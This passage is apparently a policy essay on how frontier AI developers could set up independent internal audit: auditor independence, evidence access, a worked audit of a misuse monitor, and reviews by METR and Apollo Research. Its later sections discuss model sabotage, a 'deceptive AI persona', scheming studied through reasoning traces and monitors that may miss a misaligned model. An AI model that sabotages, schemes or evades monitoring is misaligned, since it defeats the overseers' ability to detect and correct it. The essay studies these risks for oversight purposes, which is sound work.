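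An internal auditor could also report to this sort of committee. According to the framework, the committee requires its reports and information from OpenAI's leadership. On paper, OpenAI has directors who can overturn a release and advisers who can warn against it, but it scored zero for internal audit, so it has no internal auditor to tell the directors whether the evidence they received was complete. This situation closely matches the third premise of Schuett's argument.

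### Google DeepMind's council

Google DeepMind is the hardest of the three to place. In 2024 Schuett described its Responsibility and Safety Council as mostly concerned with upholding the company's AI ethics principles. A group that tells researchers whether their project meets those principles is probably in the second line. It would be in the first line if it also approved the project, but it is unclear from his description whether the council does this.

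Google DeepMind's safety framework gives little help in identifying who would hold each role. Stelling and colleagues note that it refers to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without naming them, and mentions governance reviews without explaining who carries them out or what they cover. The company scored 12% for governance, below the median and well below Anthropic (49%) and OpenAI (35%). It may have better arrangements in practice, but an outsider cannot tell who approves a risky release or who would check that approval afterwards.

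### Why attacking a model doesn't make a team independent

The job of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team is to show how the company's alignment strategies could fail. This is perhaps the closest role to an auditor's at any of these companies, but it does not by itself make the team independent, because a team can test a model adversarially while working for the people who built it.

Suppose a team spends a month trying to make a new model deceive its users, and succeeds. It gives its examples to the researchers who trained the model and helps them change the training method. The team set out to break the model, but it has also helped build the next version, which is first-line work.

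Suppose the team instead tells the chief risk officer that the researchers' tests are too weak to justify a release. The team is then challenging the researchers from inside management, as the second line should. The executives can still overrule the team, and they may have no duty to tell the board that they did.

An internal auditor would assess how well the team had done its work and whether its results reached the people who decided on the release. The auditor would report the findings to the audit committee even if the executives objected. If the team did this assessment itself, it would be judging its own work, including a training method it had helped to design.

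Gomez and colleagues see the same difficulty in recruiting internal auditors from a developer's technical and safety teams. These people have the right skills, but some would soon be auditing controls they had recently helped create. Gomez and colleagues would require a cooling-off period before they audit those controls.

The stress-testing team may well find more dangerous flaws than an auditor would, because it can spend all its time on the model. But it cannot give the board an independent opinion on how the company uses the team's findings.

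### Does any frontier developer have an internal audit function?

In 2024 Schuett wrote that none of the frontier developers seemed to have an internal audit function. He relied on public information and acknowledged that companies might have undisclosed structures or use different names for them. He also thought they lacked a chief risk officer and a board risk committee, and he could not tell whether they had a central risk function. OpenAI's Preparedness team, for instance, was responsible only for catastrophic risks from frontier AI.

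His statement seems to conflict with his earlier paper. In 2022, Schuett wrote that large technology companies all seemed to have an internal audit function, citing documents from Microsoft and Alphabet. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, so if a parent company's auditors can examine a subsidiary, at least one frontier developer already had access to an internal audit function.

Both statements can be true if the second refers only to auditors who examine the risks of frontier models. Schuett observed in 2022 that the audit teams at large technology companies often neglected the risks that AI poses to society. A corporate audit department may review accounts, payments and data protection all year and never check whether a model's biological weapons test was any good. The board can get assurance about that test only if someone puts it in the audit plan and finds an auditor who understands it.

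Microsoft's framework provides some evidence that a parent company's auditors might do this. Microsoft says the framework is subject to its wider corporate governance procedures, "including independent internal audit". Stelling and colleagues gave it 50% for internal audit, the highest score of the twelve companies, but no more than that because the auditors might be checking only whether staff followed the procedure. G42 promised independent internal audits of compliance with its policy and scored 25% for a similar reason.

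Seven companies scored zero, among them OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. For the large listed companies in this group, a zero means that the framework contains no commitment to involve an audit department, not that the company lacks one. Meta's auditors, for example, may be examining its models now even though Meta has made no public commitment that they will.

Stelling and colleagues count Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta as the frontier companies. Anthropic scored highest of the five on internal audit, with 25%. It mentioned independent validation of its risk assessments and internal reviews of compliance, but did not say that an internal audit function would carry them out. It also promised an outside review about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures. Schuett's statement therefore still described frontier developers' public commitments reasonably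 well in 2025.

Gomez and colleagues reached a similar conclusion at the end of that year. They found that developers paid outside specialists to test particular models and obtained security certificates, but found "little evidence" that anyone provided assurance about the governance of the whole company or about compliance with its safety framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the testing organisation METR, discussed three policies in which developers said they intended to explore oversight by boards or third parties. Such an intention is easy to satisfy, and neither a board nor a third party is an internal audit function.

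Anthropic released version 3 of its scaling policy while Stelling and colleagues were still writing, and their scores appear to describe the previous version. The new policy dropped the company's commitment to pause unilaterally, for reasons Anthropic explained at length. Under the old policy, an internal auditor at Anthropic who found that the safeguards were inadequate and that training had continued could report a clear breach. Without that commitment, the same facts might break no rule, and the auditor would have to argue that the policy itself was too weak.

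*From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) compares OpenAI's Preparedness Framework with its newer Frontier Governance Framework and with Anthropic's policy. It describes how a concern about a model passes through tests, safeguards and internal review before the company publishes a selective account of it. The zero that OpenAI received for internal audit predates this comparison and does not cover the newer framework. But an internal review of the kind Samadi describes is a step toward release, and the people who carry it out are in the first or second line unless they report to the board and have no part in the release decision.

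## How the chief auditor is kept independent of management

An internal auditor who reports to the board and takes no part in release decisions can still come under pressure from the chief executive if the chief executive controls the auditor's pay or prospects. The main professional rules against this pressure are in the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), which the UK's Chartered IIA says took effect on 9 January 2025. The standards apply to both in-house auditors and those from outside firms.

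### Independence without objectivity, and the reverse

The Standards define independence as freedom from conditions that may impair the audit function's ability to work without bias. Objectivity is "an unbiased mental attitude" held by the individual auditor. A board can create independence by changing contracts and reporting lines, but it can only encourage objectivity.

An auditor who reports straight to the audit committee, and whose job no executive can threaten, is independent. But if she audits a test for dangerous biological knowledge that she designed herself, she will probably struggle to see its faults, a problem the Institute of Internal Auditors calls self-review bias. An accountant with no ties to the company might judge the same test objectively, but isn't independent if the report must first go to the head of research, who can delete the worst finding before the board sees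 it.

### The charter and two reporting lines

The board sets out the internal audit function's authority, role and responsibilities in an audit charter, which also records the scope of the auditors' work, their reporting lines and the support the board expects from management. The chief audit executive drafts the charter, discusses it with the board and senior management, and submits it to the board for approval.

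The charter is most useful in a dispute. If the head of research insists that unreleased models are outside the auditors' scope, the auditors can point to the charter, which the board approved. But the Standards let a board restrict that scope to part of the organisation, so a charter could leave out research altogether.

Most chief audit executives have two reporting lines. They report functionally to the board, which approves their plan and hears their findings. They often report administratively to an executive, who handles everyday matters such as expenses and staffing. The Institute of Internal Auditors considers it leading practice for the administrative line to go to the chief executive, because this gives the auditor enough status to challenge other managers.

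Reporting administratively to a more junior executive creates a conflict. For example, a chief audit executive who reports to the chief financial officer isn't independent when auditing the treasury, which that officer runs. At an AI developer, reporting to the chief scientist would create a similar conflict if the auditors examined the company's model tests.

The Standards exempt the chief executive from this example, presumably because every department ultimately reports to the chief executive. This may be unavoidable, but the auditor then depends in everyday matters on someone who may also decide whether to release a model.

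### Hiring, dismissal and pay

Under the Standards, the board authorises the appointment and removal of the chief audit executive, with input from senior management. But the board gives senior management its views on the executive's appraisal and pay, which implies that management makes those decisions.

A chief executive who cannot dismiss the chief auditor can still put pressure on her by giving her a poor rating and a small bonus. A board that wanted more protection could have the audit committee set her pay.

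The Institute of Internal Auditors also warns against some ways of evaluating and paying auditors. If their performance ratings depend mainly on feedback from the managers they audit, they have a reason to be lenient. A bonus for each finding encourages them to report trivial faults, and a bonus linked to the audited department's revenue growth gives them a stake in its success.

The chief audit executive cannot make the board follow even the rules on appointment and removal. The Standards place their formal requirements on the auditors, and describe what the board and management should do as "essential conditions". If the board rejects one of these conditions, the chief audit executive must explain how this could harm the function's work. The parties can agree on an alternative and record their reasons. If they can't agree, she may conclude that the function does not conform to the Standards,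 and make the record available to an outside assessor.

### Disclosing interference

At least once a year, the chief audit executive must confirm to the board that internal audit is independent and report any incident that may have impaired its independence. For example, executives might withhold documents, narrow an audit that the board has approved, press the auditors to change a finding, or cut the budget until the auditors can't do their work. If the chief audit executive and management disagree about an audit, she must give the board the facts so that it can decide whether to intervene.

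The Standards also call for the board to meet privately with the chief audit executive at least once a year, and preferably every quarter. The chief auditor should normally tell senior management that these meetings took place, unless they concerned something like an executive's misconduct.

These rules rely on the chief auditor to report any pressure she is under. An auditor whose pay depends on the chief executive may persuade herself that a threat was a misunderstanding. The Standards require "professional courage" of auditors, but sensibly also call for directors to ask both the auditor and management about any restrictions on her work.

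### Past work and outside review

The Standards bar auditors from auditing their own work, and they presume that an auditor's objectivity is impaired if she audits an activity she was responsible for within the previous 12 months.

A chief audit executive sometimes has a second job, such as running the compliance department. The company then needs someone else to audit that department, for example an outside firm that reports to the board. If the second job is temporary, an independent third party must do the auditing while it lasts and for 12 months afterwards. The Institute of Internal Auditors advises the chief audit executive to discuss with the board whether 12 months is long enough.

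The audit function needs an outside quality review at least every five years. At least one reviewer must be a Certified Internal Auditor, and the board should receive the complete results directly from the reviewers so that the chief audit executive can't soften the criticism. The company can also assess itself and have an independent reviewer validate the result.

Staff from a parent company do not count as independent, so Alphabet's auditors could not carry out this review for an audit function at Google DeepMind. Two companies may not review each other, but three or more in the same industry may review one another in rotation. AI developers could do this in principle, although they would have to let competitors see how they run their audits.

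Five years is a long gap between reviews for an AI developer. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days, so about 16 could be released in that time. The Standards suggest more frequent reviews after changes in leadership or heavy staff turnover, and many AI developers would qualify.

### What banks add

The Basel Committee's *The internal audit function in banks* (2012) revised the guidance for bank supervisors in light of the financial crisis. The current version, a chapter titled *Internal audit and control frameworks* (2026), also requires a board-approved charter and makes internal audit accountable to the board or its audit committee.

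The chapter is less precise than the Standards on some points. Auditors who come from elsewhere in the bank may not audit their old work during a "sufficiently long" cooling-off period, but the chapter gives no number of months. The board should consider an outside quality review "from time to time". The chapter does not specify who appoints or removes the head of internal audit.

It is stricter about pay, which banks should set independently of the business units and second-line functions that the auditors examine. It also says that auditors should not be involved in designing or operating particular controls. If senior management and the risk function disagree significantly about the level of risk, and the risk function has not told the board, the head of internal audit should do so. An equivalent rule at an AI developer would apply when a safety team considered a model much more dangerous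 than the chief executive did.

The most important difference is the supervisor's role. The bank must promptly tell its supervisor when it appoints a head of internal audit and when that person leaves, and must explain the circumstances of the departure. The Basel Committee suggests that the supervisor consider discussing the departure with the former head. If the supervisor finds the audit function inadequate, it should require the board to write a plan to fix the problems.

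A bank chief executive who forces out the chief auditor risks having the auditor tell the banking supervisor why. This is probably a better protection than anything in the Standards, because it still works when the board sides with the chief executive. An AI developer could easily copy a bank's audit charter, but to get the same protection it would also need an outside body willing to hear from a departing auditor.

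### What the AI proposals leave open

Schuett specifies that the chief audit executive should report directly to the board, but says little else about the position. He does not say who should appoint, remove or pay the executive, and he leaves adapting the Standards to frontier AI developers to later research.

Gomez and colleagues go further when discussing how to staff the audit function. Besides a cooling-off period for recruits from technical or safety teams, they want auditors to be separate from the product and safety teams and insulated from incentives tied to developing or deploying models. But in this discussion they do not settle how the chief auditor is appointed or removed, and although they rule out certain incentives, they do not specify who sets the amount of pay.

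| | Institute of Internal Auditors | Basel Committee | Schuett | Gomez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Board authorises; management gives views | Supervisor informed; decision-maker not named | Open | Open |
| Removal | Board authorises; management gives views | Supervisor informed of circumstances; decision-maker not named | Open | Open |
| Pay | Board gives views to management | Independent of the units audited | Open | No development or deployment incentives; decision-maker open |
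| Cooling-off | At least 12 months presumed | "Sufficiently long" | Open | Required, with no set length |

Gomez and colleagues cite the Standards and the Basel guidance, so a developer that looked up their sources would find some of the missing rules. But a developer could say that its auditor "reports to the board" while the chief executive hires her, sets her bonus and can dismiss her. Both AI proposals would be better if they required the board to make all three decisions.

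Outsourcing would not remove the problem. An outside firm wants the company to renew its contract, so whoever decides on renewal has much the same power over the firm as an employer has over an in-house auditor. Gomez and colleagues also warn of conflicts of interest when the firm sells consultancy or software to the same company.

### A founder who controls the board

Gomez and colleagues list genuine independence in fast-moving, founder-led companies as one of the difficulties for internal audit. It is hardest to achieve when the founder holds most of the shareholder votes and can replace the directors. The board may still have to authorise the auditor's removal, but the founder could replace a director who refuses.

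When an organization's governing structure undermines independence, the Standards require the chief audit executive to document what limits her independence and which safeguards might help. This record is useful to an outside assessor, but it does little to protect an auditor whom the founder wants to dismiss. She can take an ethical concern about the board's chair to the entire board, but this helps her little if the chair is the founder and chose the other directors.

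The company could require directors whom the founder cannot remove to approve any decision to fire the chief auditor. It could also guarantee her a large severance payment, which might make her less afraid of losing her job. However, a founder with enough votes may be able to change the company's rules, and then only someone outside the company could reliably protect her.

### Directors chosen by a nonprofit or trust

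A nonprofit or trust can choose directors who do not owe their seats to the executives. When Schuett wrote in 2024, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could elect and remove some directors, and OpenAI's nonprofit governed the company's commercial arm.

With two bodies above management, it is less obvious which one the chief auditor works for. The Standards define the "board" in this situation as whichever body or bodies have the authority to give internal audit its powers. They also tell the chief audit executive to document the structure if it differs from the usual one. The charter would therefore have to specify whether she answers to the company's directors, the trustees or both.

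If the chief auditor answers only to the directors, the trustees may hear only what the directors pass on. If she answers to both, they may disagree about her findings or whether to dismiss her. A reasonable compromise would be to have the company's audit committee oversee her work, but send every audit report to the trustees and require their consent to remove her. This would give her some protection from directors who had become too close to management, provided the trustees read and understood the reports.

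### OpenAI's board in November 2023

The OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 had the formal power to do so, but Altman returned as chief executive and some of them had to resign.

If OpenAI had employed a chief audit executive who reported to those directors and whom only the board could remove, she might have given them better evidence if executives were withholding information. But after those directors resigned, she would have answered to a different board while working every day with a chief executive whose dismissal her evidence had supported. The new board could have removed her without breaking the Standards.

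Under the Standards, if a change on the board affects the chief auditor's reporting relationship, she should discuss the essential conditions with the board and management again. This makes sense when one director routinely replaces another. But after a crisis like OpenAI's, she would be asking them to renew her protection when she had the fewest allies.

Rules that give the board control over the auditor's job therefore protect the auditor only to the extent that the board's own position is secure. OpenAI's directors had legal authority but too little support among the people they needed to persuade. Schuett recommends complementing internal audit with outside auditors, independent red teams and ethics boards, because senior management often finds informal ways to influence internal audit. Those outsiders would not automatically get a new boss if the directors changed, though many would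 still want the company's business.

### Shares before a stock-market listing

An auditor joins an AI developer a year before it expects to list its shares on a stock market. Part of her pay is shares that could be worth $3 million after the listing (an invented figure). She then discovers that nobody has properly tested the safeguards on the company's next model. If she reports this, the company may have to delay the model and perhaps the listing.

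The Standards do not prohibit paying auditors in shares. They require auditors to avoid conflicts of interest, and the accompanying guidance warns that financial ties such as investments may be conflicts or appear to be. A chief audit executive with a conflict must disclose it to the board, but the directors may also own shares and want the stock market listing just as much.

If the value of the chief auditor's shares depends heavily on the next model, she has an incentive tied to its deployment. Under the principle from Gomez and colleagues, the company should then pay her some other way. The Basel Committee likewise says that pay should not encourage auditors to act against the objectives of internal audit.

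Shares might also make an auditor more careful if she has to keep them for many years, since a hidden fault could later ruin the company. This reason doesn't apply if she can sell soon after the listing.

Paying only a salary makes it harder to hire a chief auditor, because few people understand both AI and auditing, and the good ones could earn shares elsewhere. The company could instead offer a generous, fixed cash bonus, paid after several years whatever happened to its stock market listing. The audit committee should decide the amount.

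### An auditor from the safety team

A former member of the safety team would know where a developer's tests are weak, and might need only some training in auditing. Suppose she moves to internal audit in January, after helping to design the company's test for dangerous biological knowledge. Under the 12-month presumption, somebody else should audit that test for the rest of the year. She can audit data-centre security immediately if she had no responsibility for it.

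If she becomes chief audit executive, she should not supervise the audit of her old test either. The company could bring in outside specialists for this audit and have them report to the audit committee.

Twelve months is only a rough guide to when she can be objective. By the following January the company may have replaced her test with a new one that uses the same scoring method, so she would still be judging her own idea. The company should check whether the new test still uses her design choices, and keep her off the audit if it does.

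Both an auditor's last job and her next one can affect her independence. If she hopes to return to the safety team in two years, she may not want to embarrass its head. The Basel Committee accepts that staff will move between internal audit and other departments, and advises banks to have a written policy that avoids conflicts of interest. An AI developer could keep auditors from joining a team they had recently examined. Rules can handle this problem fairly well, because the company can find someone else for the few audits she shouldn't do.

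### Taking reports from whistleblowers

Schuett proposes that internal audit also serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. In his example, an engineer believes a model is showing early signs of seeking power. The research lead wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The engineer goes to internal audit, which takes the matter to the board.

An engineer has more reason to trust internal audit than a department within management, because internal audit is independent of the research lead. It is also inside the company, so the engineer can describe sensitive research without disclosing it to outsiders. Reporting to internal audit would improve on Anthropic's earlier policy, under which staff could report breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who also approved releases.

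Schuett admits that internal audit does not typically play this role, but the Standards allow a charter to include investigations, and auditors must report legal violations to people with authority to act on them.

The difficulty comes from his suggestion that internal audit could also advise whistleblowers on how to protect themselves and what else they could do about the misconduct. An auditor who spends a week helping the frightened engineer will find it hard to assess the complaint neutrally. The research lead, who is entitled to a fair hearing, may reasonably suspect that the auditor has taken sides. Other researchers may then be less open with her in routine audits.

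The auditor may also be unable to make the promises that a whistleblower wants. If the complaint reveals a legal violation, she may have to report it to others. She can ask the board to stop the engineer's dismissal but can't stop it herself, and a board like OpenAI's in 2023 might be replaced before it could help, so the engineer would still need whatever protection the law provides.

The company could keep most of Schuett's proposal by separating these jobs. Internal audit could receive the complaint and tell the board, while an independent lawyer advised the engineer. An auditor who had not dealt with the engineer would then investigate the claim about the model.

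The reporting channel is also a control that needs auditing. If the chief audit executive runs it, an outside reviewer should check whether the company handled complaints properly and whether anyone suffered for making them. Staff would also need a way to reach the board without going through her, in case their complaint is about internal audit.

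## What reviewers may see

Even an auditor the chief executive cannot dismiss needs evidence, and the people she audits hold most of it. The Institute of Internal Auditors therefore says internal auditors should have unrestricted access to the data, records, people and physical property they need to fulfil their mandate.

The access rule covers only what the charter puts within the auditor's scope. Because the rule is one of the "essential conditions", the auditor can ask the board and senior management for access but cannot compel them to give it.

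A good charter would let an internal auditor look up records herself instead of asking the audited team for copies. Under the Standards, evidence is more reliable when an auditor obtains it directly or from an independent source, and when other evidence corroborates it. If a head of research selects the test results for an audit, the auditor cannot tell what is missing, even if the head of research is honest.

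### Why AI developers have a reason to limit access

A leaked loan file harms the customer and the bank, but the damage is usually limited. A leak from an AI developer could be much worse. Anyone who copied a model's weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves) could run the model without the company's safeguards, and the company could not get the weights back. Detailed results from tests of dangerous capabilities might show an attacker what to ask for, and a description of the safeguards might show how to get around them.

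*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that outsiders check whether developers keep to their own safety frameworks. It warns that a reviewer might learn of a security weakness and exploit it, or store confidential files carelessly. The paper cites research that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. That figure isn't specific to auditors, and we can't infer much from it about the danger from any one reviewer without knowing how many outsiders had access.

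Reviewers can also improve security by finding weaknesses before an attacker does. Banks and cloud companies already let private firms inspect their security, as Homewood and colleagues point out.

Executives may also cite security when they are actually worried about embarrassment or helping a competitor. But fear of leaked weights cannot justify withholding board minutes or an incident report, and auditors can do much of their work without access to the weights.

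### Four kinds of information

Homewood and colleagues sort the evidence a reviewer might use into four kinds and rate how confidential each source is. Gomez and colleagues adopt the same four kinds for internal audit.

| Kind | Examples | Confidentiality | What it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Safety policies, organisation charts, board minutes | Public to medium | Who is responsible, and what the company intends |
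| Procedural | Process manuals, system documentation, approval emails | Low to medium | Whether the company has designed suitable controls |
| Operational | Staff interviews, meetings, walkthroughs of a task | Mostly medium to high | Whether people follow the procedures |
| Technical | System logs, test results, model weights | Mostly high | Whether automated controls work and the model behaves as claimed |

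Researchers draw the boundaries between these categories differently. Homewood and colleagues treat an internal incident report as procedural, whereas Gomez and colleagues count incident records as operational. Confidentiality also varies within each category. For example, access to a model through the company's public interface is technical, but any customer can have it. It would make more sense for a developer to decide on access item by item than to deny auditors a whole category.

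The evidence an auditor needs depends on what she is auditing. Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of governance (who makes decisions and who can overrule them), of the systems around a model (such as monitoring and access controls) and of the model itself. An auditor can use unredacted minutes and interviews to learn whether the board heard about a safety concern before a release. She needs the test results to judge the quality of a test of dangerous capabilities.

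Operational information is often the hardest to replace. For example, Gomez and colleagues cite audits connected with Boeing's 737 MAX, which found that staff systematically failed to follow documented procedures.

Collecting operational and procedural evidence can also change it. Homewood and colleagues warn that employees may censor themselves, or move sensitive discussions to channels that leave no record, if they know that a reviewer will read their messages. But they also cite research suggesting that employees sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have not told senior management. An auditor would probably learn more by talking to employees privately than by reading their email.

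### Reasonable and limited assurance

An auditor who gives reasonable assurance has enough suitable evidence to make a wrong conclusion unlikely. Limited assurance is weaker, because the auditor did less work or could not get some of the evidence.

Gomez and colleagues write that reasonable assurance requires a minimum level of access, below which an auditor can offer only limited assurance. The Institute of Internal Auditors' glossary sets no such level. It says only that the strength of assurance depends on the nature, timing and extent of the auditor's procedures. An auditor with full access but only two days may therefore also be limited to offering limited assurance.

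The Standards offer a useful test of whether evidence is sufficient. A prudent, informed and competent person should be able to repeat the auditor's work and reach the same conclusions. Suppose an auditor asks executives whether anyone has ever switched off a safeguard, and they say no. A second auditor could ask the same question and get the same answer, but neither would know whether it was true without the records of when the safeguard was running.

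Restricted access may not weaken the conclusion when the question is narrow. Gomez and colleagues suggest, for example, checking whether the model the company released is the version it tested. The company can compute a short digital fingerprint of each set of weights while an auditor watches, and the auditor can then compare the fingerprints without seeing the weights.

METR's review of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, addressed a narrow question. OpenAI had tested whether someone could retrain the model to reach dangerous levels of capability. According to Gomez and colleagues, METR assessed the testing method and recommended changes using only documentation, without seeing the weights or running its own tests. METR could judge whether the method was adequate, but could not confirm that OpenAI's staff had carried it out properly.

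Limited assurance is dangerous when the board mistakes it for the stronger kind. Directors may be reassured by "We found no problems" if they don't know that the auditors could examine only three of the company's ten monitoring systems. Gomez and colleagues want auditors to label limited assurance explicitly and explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusions. That explanation should appear next to the conclusion, since a busy director may not read an appendix.

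### Auditing a misuse monitor

Suppose an AI developer has software that screens customers' conversations for attempts to get help with cyberattacks. Under the company's policy, the software screens every conversation, an analyst examines each alert within four hours, and the company suspends the account if the analyst confirms the misuse. The board wants to know whether the system works. (The company and all the figures are invented.)

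The auditor starts with structural information: the policy, an organisation chart and some board minutes. She confirms that the board approved the policy and that a named executive is responsible for it. She also notices that the policy covers customers but not the company's own staff, who use more powerful, unreleased models. This is a valuable finding, but she doesn't yet know whether the screening software exists.

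She learns how the monitoring is supposed to work from the process manual and system documentation, which are procedural information. The analysts work Monday to Friday, so nobody will look at an alert from Friday night until Monday morning. The company therefore cannot meet its four-hour limit at weekends, even if everyone follows the manual. Otherwise the design looks sound.

She then turns to operational information and interviews six analysts in private. Two admit that on busy days they close low-scoring alerts in bulk without reading them. She also pulls 30 incident records and finds that analysts examined only 21 of the alerts within four hours. She now knows that the human part of the system often fails in practice. But an incident record exists only if the software raised an alert, so the records would look the same even if the software were missing half of the attacks.

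Technical information can reveal problems that interviews miss. According to the live logs, customers held 10 million conversations last week, but the monitoring software screened only 8.5 million. The rest bypassed it because of an update to the company's phone app. None of the analysts knew about this, so no interview could have uncovered it. The auditor also submits 200 scripted requests for help with an attack, and the software flags 150. She can now tell the board, with reasonable assurance, that the monitor does not work as the policy requires.

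If the company had refused her the logs, she could still have reported the weekend gap and the unread alerts. A few bad records are enough to show that a control has failed. A favourable conclusion is much harder to support, because the auditor has to rule out failures where nobody has complained. A developer whose safeguards work well therefore has much to gain from letting auditors see its logs.

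She needed only two totals from the logs and permission to run her own test, so she did not have to read any customers' conversations either. Auditors can often work with less sensitive evidence if they ask for exactly what they need. When they need more, Homewood and colleagues suggest masking personal data or viewing it on the company's premises.

Even with the logs, the auditor would not know how many real attackers get past the monitor, since they may try methods her scripts don't include. Gomez and colleagues similarly note that an audit of monitoring and response systems cannot establish how often people defeat a model's own safeguards. The board would also need an audit of the model to learn that.

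### Showing sensitive material safely

The simplest safeguard is tiered access, which gives each auditor only what her job requires. In the scheme from Gomez and colleagues, generalist auditors can use the company's ordinary systems to read governance documents, policies, and personnel and finance records. Technical evaluators can also examine model weights, red-team logs, dangerous-capability tests and forensic evidence from security incidents, but only in a secure environment.

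Tiers reduce the number of people who could leak the most dangerous material. But some problems are visible only to a person who has seen both tiers. For example, a generalist might read in the minutes that executives told the board a model had passed its tests, while an evaluator reads in the logs that it failed one. Unless the two compare what they have read, neither will realise that someone misled the board. The chief audit executive, or at least one senior auditor, should be able to see both tiers.

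The secure environment, called a clean room, is usually virtual. The evaluator works on a remote desktop that is cut off from outside networks and has no working clipboard, external drives or screen capture. Gomez and colleagues would reserve physical rooms at the developer's headquarters, similar to those governments use for classified documents, for items such as the encryption keys that protect the weights.

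A clean room makes it hard to take evidence away, but auditors must document their work so that others can check it. The company could solve this by keeping the auditor's working papers inside the clean room and giving later reviewers access there. Gomez and colleagues also want evidence handled to recognised chain-of-custody standards, so that anyone can tell who opened or changed a file.

Time limits end an auditor's access after an agreed period, and rate limits cap how much she can retrieve in that period. Both make it harder to copy a large amount of material. They work well when an auditor wants a sample, but badly when she is looking for something rare. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 reveals a serious failure, and the auditor may read 500 randomly chosen conversations a day for ten days. She has only about a 5% chance of seeing one of these failures. She would do much better if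 she could search all the conversations for warning signs and then read the 5,000 most suspicious.

The company can also record everything an auditor does during a session. This discourages theft and protects an honest auditor if something leaks later, but it could show managers what she suspects before she has finished investigating. If she is auditing the security team, that team should not monitor her. The records could go to a security specialist outside the audited department, who would look at them only if there were signs of a leak.

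These measures are consistent with the rule of unrestricted access. The Institute of Internal Auditors accepts that companies may monitor access and protect information with encryption and physical controls. It also says the chief audit executive should periodically confirm that auditors still need the access they have. A company can reasonably decide where and how an auditor reads a file, as long as she can read it.

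Homewood and colleagues add cheaper measures from other industries, such as vetting reviewers like new employees, escorting them, and making them check documents in and out. Their "minimalist" review avoids most of the security problem by using only structural information. A developer could arrange this quickly, but the reviewer would learn what the company intends to do and almost nothing about whether it does it.

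### When management refuses

Suppose the auditor of the misuse monitor asks for the live logs, and the head of security refuses because the logs contain sensitive customer data. The Standards call this a "scope limitation", and the chief audit executive must take it to the board if the auditors cannot settle it with management.

The board is the right body to decide, since it will rely on the audit. But it may know little about security, and the person explaining the danger will often be the executive who refused. Directors could ask an outside security specialist whether a clean room would reduce the risk enough. They could also ask why the company trusts its own analysts with the same logs every day.

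The Standards also require auditors who cannot obtain relevant evidence to consider whether to report that as a finding. This is sensible because a refusal may reveal something about the company's attitude to being checked. It might also have an innocent explanation, such as a contract that forbids sharing a customer's data.

Gomez and colleagues say that auditors should offer only limited assurance if the company cannot provide technical access even with safeguards. But they leave open who decides whether the company can provide it. If management decides, executives who expect auditors to find a serious failure in the logs can choose limited assurance, and they might gladly do so because the worst they face is a cautious paragraph in the audit report.

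A better rule would let management set security conditions but allow only the audit committee to refuse access. The committee would have to record its reasons, and the auditors would mention any refusal next to their conclusion. This would not help when the directors want to avoid bad news, but it would stop an executive from quietly narrowing an audit of his own department.

Delaying information can obstruct an audit as effectively as refusing to provide it. The Institute of Internal Auditors counts failure to provide information promptly as interference. If the auditor receives the logs two months late, the company may already have released the model and started work on the next one. An AI developer's audit charter should therefore set a deadline, perhaps five working days, after which any unmet request goes automatically to the audit committee.

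Outside reviewers are in a weaker position because the company can choose what to share with them, and Homewood and colleagues expect that it will. A reviewer who objects can decline to publish, or can publish and explain what was missing, but either option harms the company's reputation only if people notice.

### What METR and Apollo Research saw

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the company's deployed models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic described the report as practice for possible future obligations under its Responsible Scaling Policy, and released it with an internal review and an independent review by METR.

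For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of the report and a draft of the internal review by Anthropic's stress-testing team. It also shared sample data from its alignment tests and the internal evidence behind its decision that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed a capability threshold for autonomy. METR then asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions METR expected its assessment to depend on.

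METR followed up in writing and in calls with staff. For example, it asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors, and about a "deceptive AI persona" that had appeared in early versions of a model. It agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low but thought Anthropic might be overconfident about how reliably its monitoring would catch a misaligned model.

METR saw considerably more than the public documents, and this access changed the result of its review. An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The published version lists 3 significant and 9 minor, partly because Anthropic had revised its report in the meantime. METR could also tell the public that the redactions were relatively small and, on balance, justified.

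METR describes three forms of nonpublic evidence, namely existing internal material, written answers and interviews. None of them involves METR searching Anthropic's systems itself. METR received a sample of the test data and could not publish the answers to its checklist. Gomez and colleagues conclude that METR's assurance rested mainly on Anthropic's answers about detailed assumptions, not on direct inspection of the sensitive evidence behind them.

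METR found the report's evidence "reasonably complete" and could compare Anthropic's claims with its own earlier measurements of Claude models. It would have had a good chance of noticing if Anthropic had badly misdescribed what its models could do, but much less chance of noticing an internal incident that nobody mentioned. For instance, it asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report, but had to rely on Anthropic for the answer.

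For its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) again received the unredacted report and a draft of the stress-testing team's review, along with answers to more than two dozen questions. It published two versions of this review and promised an update if Anthropic changed the public report in ways that materially affected METR's opinions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew partly on a copy of Anthropic's report with five passages that the public version leaves out.

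Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, received narrower but more technical access from OpenAI. It was studying scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. Gomez and colleagues report that Apollo could inspect the hidden reasoning traces of the models o3 and o4-mini for a limited time and at a limited rate. These traces are the text a model generates while working towards an answer.

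The traces let Apollo examine direct evidence of the models' behaviour instead of relying on OpenAI's account of it. But Apollo could not tell from the traces whether OpenAI's leaders took the results seriously or followed the company's own safety framework. In its reviews of Anthropic, by contrast, METR could question staff about their reasoning but saw less of the raw evidence.

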